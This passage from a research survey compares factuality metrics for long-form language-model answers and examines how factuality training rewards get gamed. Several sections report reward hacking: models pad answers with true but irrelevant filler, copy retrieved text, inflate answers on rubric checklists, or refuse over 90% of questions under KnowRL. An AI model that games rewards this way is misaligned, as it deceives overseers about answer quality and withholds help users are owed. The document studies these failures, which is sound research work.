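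After filtering, FactGRPO was the only long-answer method that significantly improved on the untrained model, with an F1@K on biographies of 0.342 compared with 0.325. The gain is fragile, since it is no longer significant when $K$ is raised from 20 to 23, but it is surprising for a model that had mainly learned to pad its answers.

The Meta team's own results are better evidence that such a reward can teach filler, because their training ran to the end. After imitation, their model averaged 17.5 supported claims, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's 51.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning on precision alone raised the number of supported claims to 30.0 and lowered the win rate to 43.5%. With the detail term, the figures were 38.3 and 36.9%, while the number of unsupported claims hardly changed. Eight more true claims per answer, with almost no new errors and less satisfied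 readers, is what one would expect from filler. (The reader was a model, and the team didn't count irrelevant claims, so this is still indirect.)

The same results suggest that filler explains only part of the published improvement. The main model made 10.8 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 22.1 before training, and adding true statements would not have reduced that number. A model could reduce its errors by writing about immigration law instead of Leon Wildes, but if it did this often, its win rate should have fallen below 50%.

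Factuality training can increase the share of supported claims without adding claims overall. Amatya and colleagues compared the model FactAlign's developers released with the model it was trained from. The released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones, and the total stayed at about 45 per answer. When Amatya's team tried training a smaller model with FactAlign, the average answer shrank from 705 words to 593, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. The shorter answers therefore contained slightly more claims in total, and unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones, which a length limit alone would not have caught.

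### Rewarding only answers without errors

One remedy is to give no partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier to check the whole answer against a set of retrieved documents, without splitting it into claims or counting them. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

Under this rule, an answer with one error gets zero whether it has 5 true claims or 50, so adding true filler doesn't help. Each added claim that might be false also makes an error more likely. If the model admitted that it didn't know who Diego Suarez was, it would get the full reward, and adding a paragraph about garden designers would gain nothing.

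Chen and colleagues trained the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with this reward and with others. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, averaged over biographies and a second set of questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length. The results for the larger model were as follows.

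| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Both rewards reduced errors by a similar amount, but the VeriScore reward, which had no relevance term in this experiment, made the answers much less appealing. Chen and colleagues report that this model had learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to replace details with general statements that were trivially true. They give examples but don't say how often this happened. Still, this is a second case, from different researchers and with a different model, in which answer quality fell after training on factual precision.

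In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had stopped making most of its false claims. With $K$ at 26, F1@K would rise from about 0.31 to 0.43, so in this case the usual score would be higher for the shorter, more accurate answers.

The all-or-nothing rule itself matters. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model again produced true but less relevant statements. Setting a 50% pass mark on VeriScore also lowered answer quality. Filler can still help an answer pass such a mark. An answer with 4 of its 9 claims supported fails, but adding two true filler claims raises it to 6 of 11, which passes.

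The rule can also make answers too short, because a very short answer is the easiest way to avoid errors. A penalty for straying too far from the original model prevents this. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty low, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it solved the problem. The verifier also checks only for contradictions, so an invented detail that no document mentions can pass. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) objects that all-or-nothing rules can also discourage the thorough coverage that some long answers need.

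KnowRL shows how strongly a reward can push a model towards refusing to answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ for attempting an answer and 1 for refusing, so refusing gets the higher reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds. In four of the five runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 96% of the time. The exception was the run that followed the published settings, including an initial imitation stage.

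On 500 short factual questions, the released KnowRL model's score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 after training because the score excludes refusals. The model refused 93% of the questions and answered only two correctly, compared with nine before training.

### Leaving out what the model is unsure of

*Only Say What You Know* changes the training examples instead of the reward. A reasoning model first writes its chain of thought and an answer. VeriScore then checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step gets the label reliable or unreliable depending on the share of its claims that the evidence supports. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps and adds nothing new. The model then learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the cautious answer by itself.

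In a sample of 1,000 training examples, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The next table compares models trained this way with models trained on the two rewards. The figures are F1@K, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five sets of questions.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.60 | 65.63 | 67.49 | 61.51 |
| VeriScore as reward | 59.93 | 65.16 | 69.15 | 67.95 |
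| All-or-nothing reward | 59.73 | 65.76 | 68.48 | 68.10 |
| Labels and cautious answers | 63.23 | 69.11 | 73.05 | 71.79 |

The two rewards did little or nothing for the small Qwen models and clearly helped Llama. The Qwen3-8B result looks inconsistent with the large drop in hallucinations that Chen and colleagues found, but the two studies used different training questions and measures. A gain in precision raises F1@K less if the model also makes fewer supported claims.

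Extra claims probably don't explain the gains in the last row, because the final answers of the three Qwen models (the two smaller ones after a further round of training) were 56% to 63% shorter than before. Shortening answers that much must also have removed some true statements or some text without any claims. F1@K would not fully reflect that loss, because supported claims beyond $K$ get no credit.

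However, the method can't detect filler, because the labels record only whether a step is true. A step about what garden designers do would count as reliable. The method's advantage over training with a reward is that the model imitates answers from which GPT-5 has only removed material, so training doesn't push it toward whatever raises a score.

While *Only Say What You Know* deals with errors, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) deals with empty sentences in answers based on retrieved documents. It treats copying from the documents as reward hacking, since a copied sentence almost always passes a check against its source. To remove trivially true sentences, it checks each sentence against the question alone. A sentence saying that garden designers design gardens would probably fail that test, because the question already mentions a garden designer, but one naming Gertrude Jekyll as a famous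 example might pass.

### What lenient verifiers teach

None of these studies could compare the reward with each answer's true quality, because nobody can compute the true quality of a biography. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (V, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where true quality can be computed. A computer program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters has to explain the decision by naming the features that led to it. Since there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, the researchers can calculate exactly which features mattered.

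They trained the model with an exact verifier and with several flawed ones. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Another checked only whether the model had named the features that mattered. Neither penalized unnecessary features, so naming nearly every feature was a safe strategy. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | Its own score after training | True score | Features named, start and end | Words, start and end |
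|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 |
| Are the named features enough? | 0.940 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 |
| Are the important features there? | 0.974 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 |

With both lenient verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations, which got worse while receiving nearly perfect rewards. In one example from late in training, it named eight features when only three determined the decision. The explanations also got shorter, so a length check would again have missed the problem.

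This is the demonstration that the FactGRPO reproduction lacks, because the same model trained under the same conditions with the exact verifier did not pad its answers. V and colleagues repeated the comparison for the first lenient verifier with other software, models and settings. In all ten repetitions, the model trained with the lenient verifier ended with a lower true score than the one trained with the exact verifier, and the difference was clear in seven. The gap was much smaller than in the original experiments, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with 0.22, and they couldn't find out why.

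Naming a few features is much simpler than writing a biography, so we can infer little about factuality training from the size of the effect. But the same mechanism applies, because VeriScore can credit true but irrelevant claims, just as these verifiers can accept unnecessary features.

V and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to such rewards. Factual precision penalizes only false claims, so the equivalent term here would count irrelevant claims against the answer, as the human annotators did in the original FActScore study. That requires a filter that can identify irrelevant claims. If only 55% of the claims a filter removes are irrelevant, training would often penalize a model for useful context.

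A stronger verifier doesn't fix a reward that leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the model increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. By the end of the medical training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria for which it had newly received credit, up from 39% at the start. With a better verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

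Even with the better verifier, the medical answers became longer and denser with claims, including incorrect ones. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the criteria, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

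Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the criteria, which put 90.2% of their total weight on rewarding an answer for containing something and only 8.6% on penalizing faults. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. They did not train a model on a more balanced list, so they present the imbalance only as a likely cause.

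## Scores that ask whether the important facts are covered

Several newer scores start with a list of facts that a good answer should contain, so they can depend on which facts an answer covers and not only on how many true claims it makes. They differ in who writes the list, whether some facts count more than others, and how they treat claims that aren't on it.

### Recall against reference facts

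Take again the answer with 8 claims, 6 of them supported, and give it some content. Someone asks what Marie Curie discovered and which Nobel Prizes she won. The answer correctly says that she discovered polonium, discovered radium, won the 1911 chemistry prize, was born in Warsaw, married Pierre Curie and taught at the University of Paris. It wrongly says that she shared the physics prize in 1905 and had three daughters. Suppose the reference facts are these:

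1. Curie discovered polonium.
2. Curie discovered radium.
3. Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
4. Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
5. Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes.

The answer covers facts 1, 2 and 4, so its reference recall is

$$R_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\text{reference facts in the answer}}{\text{all reference facts}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60.$$

The last column of the next table gives the harmonic mean of precision and reference recall.

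| Answer | Claims | Precision | F1@20 | Reference recall | F1 with reference recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Chemistry prize restated twelve times | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Twelve true filler claims added | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Fact 5 added | 9 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Reference recall stays at 0.60 when the answer repeats the chemistry prize, because each reference fact counts only once. Adding the one missing fact raises recall to 0.80. Recall doesn't penalize filler, though, and the combined score still rises with padding, from 0.67 to 0.72, because half of it is ordinary precision.

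Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, apply this formula to FactRBench, a set of 1,096 prompts, with 649 from real conversations with chatbots and 447 from four moderated Reddit forums, such as r/askscience. The team removed questions with too many acceptable answers to list in full, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

For the chatbot prompts, the reference facts come from answers that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B each gave to the question. The team kept every claim that a web search supported, about 71 per answer. For the Reddit questions, the facts come from popular human replies, almost three per question.

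The splitter, called VeriFact, repairs claims before fact-checking. It starts with SAFE's claims, and three models check for any that have lost a condition or a comparison. In a trial with 451 of SAFE's claims, four people judged about 13% incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. Repairs also affect precision. When people completed such claims by hand, the verdict changed for a quarter of them, and the number of supported claims fell sharply.

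Here are the results, in percent, for four of the twelve models tested, all from 2024.

| Model | Precision, chatbot prompts | Recall, model-made lists | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, human-made lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 16.5 |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2 | 67.3 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.0 | 64.1 | 78.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 68.3 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 12.7 |

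### What a list inherits from its makers

Precision differs moderately between the two kinds of question, but recall falls sharply. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of human answers. People with different expertise bring up different facts, so a list that pools their replies contains more facts than any one of them wrote. A recall of 16.5% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o left out five sixths of what a reader needed.

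GPT-4o's recall is about ten points higher than Mistral-123B's on the model-made lists (77.1% against 67.3%), but the two models tie on the human-made lists. Since GPT-4o helped to write the model-made lists, the team marks its recall there as possibly inflated. The published counts show roughly how much this could matter. GPT-4o's answers supplied about a quarter of the facts. If GPT-4o covers all of those, it needs to cover only 69% of the other models' facts to reach 77.1%, which is close to Mistral-123B's recall on the full lists. Most of the lead may therefore come from scoring GPT-4o against facts taken from its own answers.

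The lists of important facts can also contain restatement. In one published example, the question was why English is not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1-70B replied in one sentence that English is the most widely spoken language and the usual one in government, but that no federal law makes it official. The reply doesn't explain why, yet its precision was perfect and its recall was 33.72%. To get that figure, the list must have had at least 86 facts, with 29 of them counted as covered. One sentence can hardly contain 29 different facts, so the list probably repeats the same few points (unless the printed reply is abridged or the verifier was very lenient). Several writers who each mention that the country has no official language would produce such a list.

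Splitting a fact into smaller ones has a similar effect. If the maker of the Curie list had split the 1911 prize into four facts, the original answer would cover six of eight entries, and its recall would be 0.75 instead of 0.60. Repetition in an answer doesn't raise its reference recall, but whoever writes the list can still give a fact extra weight by repeating or splitting it.

*Beyond Precision* takes its reference facts from retrieved pages and merges duplicates before scoring. It clusters facts that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each cluster. The resulting lists are short, averaging 7.4 to 11.4 facts on three sets of questions.

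The retrieved pages may also be incomplete. On biographies, the best of six models reached a recall of 10.9% and a precision of 14.1%. Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 8.0%, whereas Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% for its biographies when they searched the web for each claim. The tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the retrieved pages often lacked the facts in question. A model that draws on other sources will then miss facts on the list, and the facts it states that aren't on the list will count as unsupported.

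The instructions for extracting facts also favour "something unusual about the topic" and discourage general statements. This keeps obvious material off the list, but it can also exclude a basic fact the reader wanted, such as a person's profession. CORE's preference for surprising claims has the same drawback.

Short lists do make wasted length visible. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini's recall was 44.4% and GPT-4o mini's 42.6%. With 7.4 facts on the average list, some 21 extra claims covered about an eighth of one additional reference fact, while precision was ten points lower. (Some of those claims may have been useful facts that the list lacked.)

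*Beyond Precision* concludes that models are generally much better at precision than at recall. Its LongFact results don't fit that conclusion well, since three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

### Giving important facts more weight

Equal weights treat the discovery of radium and a remark about Curie's teaching alike whenever both are on the list. *Beyond Precision* therefore has a model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With relevance $r$ and salience $s$, the importance of a fact is

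$$\text{imp} = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and the first four Curie facts get top ratings, so each has an importance of 2. Fact 5 gets a 4 for relevance and a 3 for salience, so its importance is 1.25. The original answer covers facts with a total importance of 6 out of 9.25, so its weighted recall is 0.65. Repeating the chemistry prize doesn't change this score, just as it didn't with equal weights.

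*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* introduces a set of scores called VITAL, which take importance into account in precision as well as recall. A model labels each claim in the answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, without considering whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of the answer's vital claims that are supported. VITAL recall is the share of vital reference facts that the answer covers.

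To test the scores, the researchers collected 6,733 questions from six datasets and had GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph. GPT-4o then made two altered versions of each paragraph, one that omits the most important piece of information and one that falsifies it. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified version changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. These are the average scores, in percent, for the 3,000 questions with a single answer.

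| Score | Normal answer | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| VITAL precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all reference facts | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| VITAL recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Falsifying the key information lowered FActScore by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. Removing it lowered VITAL recall by 25 points but had almost no effect on FActScore or VITAL precision, because precision measures only what an answer contains.

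Much of the added sensitivity comes from shorter lists, where each missing fact lowers the score more. The full list averaged 12.1 reference facts, so the 8.6-point drop in ordinary recall amounts to about one fact. The vital list averaged 3.1 facts, so a 25-point drop amounts to slightly less than one.

The benefit shrinks when a question has no single answer. Falsification lowered VITAL precision by 7 points and FActScore by 5 for biographies and other open-ended requests. The model labelled 11 claims per answer as vital, compared with 4 for single-answer questions, so one error again made little difference.

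A stricter version flags an answer if any vital claim in it is unsupported. On single-answer questions, it flagged 90% of the falsified answers but also 45% of the normal ones. Some of the normal answers must have contained real errors, so the 45% isn't a false-alarm rate, but you can't tell much about an answer's quality from a flag alone. The corresponding check for missing facts is even less selective on open-ended questions, where it flagged 87% of the normal answers and 91% of those with something removed.

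Restatement can raise VITAL precision, but filler should not. In the Curie answer, the vital claims are the two discoveries, the chemistry prize and the wrong date for the physics prize, so VITAL precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Twelve true remarks about Warsaw would be labelled "less important" and leave the score at 0.75. Twelve restatements of the chemistry prize would all count as vital and raise it to 15/16, or 0.94. The labelling prompt makes this likely because it instructs the model to keep every claim and label each one. Neither kind of padding changes the stricter flag, because the wrong date triggers it no matter how many true claims surround it.

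### Who decides what is important

The labels and ratings come from a model, and readers may not agree with them. For example, a student writing about radioactivity needs Curie's discoveries, while someone planning a walk through Warsaw wants to know where she was born. The VITAL study finds no established answer to whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace in a biography, and it leaves the choice of numerical weights open. It tried weights that fall steadily from the top-ranked claim to the last, but did not adopt them because they would make each claim strictly more important than the next.

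Using several models to list the important facts wouldn't necessarily help, because agreement between models is poor evidence that the list reflects what readers want. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) inferred which information models prioritize from what they keep when they summarize a text at different lengths. The models were consistent and largely agreed with each other, but their choices matched people's judgments only weakly. The models' direct ratings of a question's importance didn't match their own choices either.

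*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 150 search tasks based on popular topics on social media. Each task is divided into parts, and the person who wrote the task judges how important each part is by estimating how a user would rate an answer that failed on that part alone. A part is essential if the answer would be unhelpful, and less important if the answer would still be acceptable. Parts can also be grouped if missing one is tolerable but missing several is not.

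This is easier to judge than a number from 1 to 5, because it refers to a consequence for the reader. Han and colleagues also give an answer the lowest of four ratings if it fails on all the essential parts, rather than simply averaging the parts, so a long section on a minor part can't make up for the failure. The estimates still come from one person imagining other users, and someone has to make them for each new task.

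### Lists, sequences and open sets

A plain list of facts works better for a question about Curie's prizes than for one about which dishes use a certain ingredient, because there may be dozens of good examples of such dishes and an answer needs only a few. FactRBench leaves out questions like the one about dishes. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, from Meta, describes a benchmark, GAMUT, that includes them. GAMUT's 1,813 questions are about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. For example, someone looking at a pastry might ask how bakers make the layers.

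Each question has a structured description of a complete answer. It can contain single facts, lists that require every item, lists that require only a few items, steps in a fixed order, and relationships between things. Each element belongs to one of three levels: Answer-Critical, Valuable or Context. Fixed rules then turn the description into simple checks for a judge model.

Suppose the description has an Answer-Critical list of seven suitable dishes. The rules produce one Answer-Critical check for whether the answer names at least two of them, and seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. An answer that names two dishes passes the Answer-Critical check, but one that names five scores higher. For a process, the rules produce one check per step and another for the order of the steps, so an answer can lose credit for giving true steps in the wrong order.

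For each check, the judge decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, omits the content or contradicts it. With $M$, $H$, $O$ and $C$ as the numbers of these verdicts, the score for one level is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5H - 2C}{M + H + O + 2C}.$$

In the total score, Answer-Critical content has a weight of 0.6, Valuable content 0.3 and Context 0.1. If a question has no checks at one level, the other levels share its weight.

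In the Curie example, let facts 1 to 4 be Answer-Critical and fact 5 Valuable. The original answer meets three Answer-Critical checks and contradicts the one about the 1903 prize, which gives $(3-2)/(3+2) = 0.20$. It omits fact 5, so the Valuable score is 0. If the missing Context weight is split between the two levels in proportion to their own weights, the total is 0.13. Repeating the statement about the chemistry prize twelve times does not change this total. Removing the false statement about the physics prize would raise it to 0.50, so omitting the year scores higher than getting it wrong. The false claim about three daughters does not affect the score because no check covers children.

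The penalty for contradictions can also change which model scores higher. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer checks than Claude Opus 4.6 (45.3% compared with 49.2%) but contradicted half as many (2.6% compared with 5.2%), and scored higher overall, 53.1% to 50.5%. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%, omitting 29.2% of the content in the checks and contradicting 4.1%. It scored 73.7% when the questions named their subject instead of showing it in a photograph, so a sizeable part of the difficulty was identifying the subject, not giving a complete answer.

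Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted these descriptions, then checked and extended them. A small in-house team revised the results in two rounds, because a general pool of annotators could not improve on the drafts. The average question has 15 checks, and 94% of all checks cite a passage from the web.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged all the answers instead, it produced the same ranking and also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.7%. This is good evidence that the Gemini judge did not favour its own answers. But both judges used the same checks, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the descriptions Gemini drafted reflect what Gemini tends to include. The FactRBench results are a reason to test for this, perhaps by having another model draft the descriptions for a sample of questions and rescoring the answers.

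### When filler costs nothing

GAMUT handles open sets more fairly than a fixed list does, but a valid dish outside the seven still gets no credit. The same happens in the Curie example if the answer adds, correctly, that she was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Most people who asked about her prizes would be glad to know this, but it isn't on the list, so reference recall gives it no more credit than an irrelevant remark.

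One way to discourage filler is to count everything off the list against the answer. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve groups of people, does this when it tests whether an assistant recalls stored facts. If an answer contains $H$ of the reference facts and $E$ other factual points, its precision is

$$\frac{H}{H+E}.$$

The original Curie answer has 3 reference facts and 5 other points, for a precision of 0.38. Adding twelve filler claims would lower it to 3/20, or 0.15, but adding the fact about the first woman would also lower it, to 3/9. Penalizing points outside the list is reasonable when the question has a definite answer and the list is complete, as with a question about what someone said last week. For an open question, it has the same weakness as CitizenQuery-UK, where a true statement from another government page counted as unsupported.

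People can instead list what an answer should avoid. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) has them sort short statements, called nuggets, into things an answer must have, should have and should avoid. Answers then aren't penalized for useful additions that nobody thought of, but filler also goes unpenalized unless someone foresaw it, and most filler is hard to foresee.

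Whether unpenalized filler matters in practice depends on how people use the score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges it tested, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. These answers did better because they covered more of the criteria. A general tendency to write more gave no advantage when the paper compared two models. One model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's, around 520 characters compared with 230, but their average scores were practically equal, at 0.868 and 0.875.

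Those models had not trained on the score. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training on lists of criteria nearly tripled the length of medical answers, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to meeting the criteria that required something to be absent. On HealthBench, answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The relation between length and criteria met is a correlation, and some of the added text was surely useful. But if extra material carries no penalty and might meet another criterion, training favors including it.

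### Counting each fact once

A simpler remedy for restatement, which needs no reference list, is to merge repeated claims and then compute precision as usual. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) do this in *TriQua* with a more structured kind of claim.

Their splitter writes a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France / is located in / Europe". If a fact depends on a date, a place or a condition, the splitter attaches that as a qualifier. The statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, becomes a basic fact with two qualifiers. The basic fact and each qualifier count as one unit, so the statement has three. If only the year is wrong, two of the three units are still supported, whereas VeriScore would mark the whole claim wrong. The score is

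$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{distinct supported units}}{\text{all distinct units}}.$$

If each Curie claim counts as one unit for simplicity, the original answer scores 6/8, or 0.75. Adding twelve restatements leaves the score at 0.75, provided the scorer merges all of them with the claims they repeat. Adding twelve filler claims raises it to 0.90, because each is a distinct true fact. Merging duplicates therefore stops restatements from raising the score, but not filler. VITAL precision, by contrast, rises with restatements and is unaffected by filler.

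Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested how much merging helps on ordinary text, using 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study, which people had split and checked by hand. They computed the score with and without merging, using five models to split and verify the text, and compared the results with the human scores.

| Model used for scoring | Correlation without merging | Correlation with merging | Average error without merging | Average error with merging |
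|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| GLM-5 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.902 | 0.908 | 0.082 | 0.079 |

Merging raised the correlation every time, but only by 0.002 to 0.011. Scoring qualifiers as separate units, instead of judging each claim as a whole, reduced the average error two to five times as much as merging did.

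Many of the repeats that merging removed probably came from the splitter rather than the biographies. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger illustrate merging with a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. The sentence mentions the club once, but the splitter produces one fact for each trophy and attaches "played for Corinthians" to both.

The small gain suggests that exact repetition was not a major source of error in these biographies, but it doesn't show that repetition was rare. Precision also barely changed when CORE removed almost half the claims from a larger set of biographies.

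The ChatGPT biographies are also a mild case. They date from 2023 and average about 23 claims each, which leaves little room for an overview and a recap. The step may also miss reworded repeats. The splitter is instructed not to give the same fact in different words, but it processes a text in pieces of about 300 characters, with only the previous piece as context. It would therefore extract the claims in a long answer's recap again. Merging would then have to identify "received the chemistry prize in 1911" and "won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" as the same fact, and the published method describes no comparison of meanings.

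### What plain precision still does

TriQua deliberately reports no recall. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger argue that choosing a $K$ or compiling reference facts adds subjective decisions. The examples above support this. GPT-4o's lead over Mistral-123B depended on who wrote the list, and the recall of the Curie answer rose from 0.60 to 0.75 when one fact was split into four.

Reference lists also take a lot of work. GAMUT needed several rounds of human revision, and that work has to be repeated for each new question. VeriFact runs several models over each answer, and for the chatbot prompts it stored some 1,700 to 2,150 web pages per model answer as evidence. VITAL needs less computation, with one extra model call per answer to label the claims, but its recall still requires reference facts. Plain precision takes little work and can score any answer to any question once someone has a splitter,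 a verifier and a source of evidence.

Precision also catches errors that the newer scores miss. The false claim that Curie had three daughters did not affect reference recall, weighted recall, VITAL precision or the GAMUT score. Only a check of every claim would find it. A biographer who copied the number into a book would care more about that error than about any of the five facts on the list.

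Precision measures something narrower than the other scores do, and padding can distort even that measurement. Reporting the numbers of distinct true and false claims alongside precision would make the distortion easy to spot. In the Curie example, restatement leaves those numbers unchanged at six true and two false.
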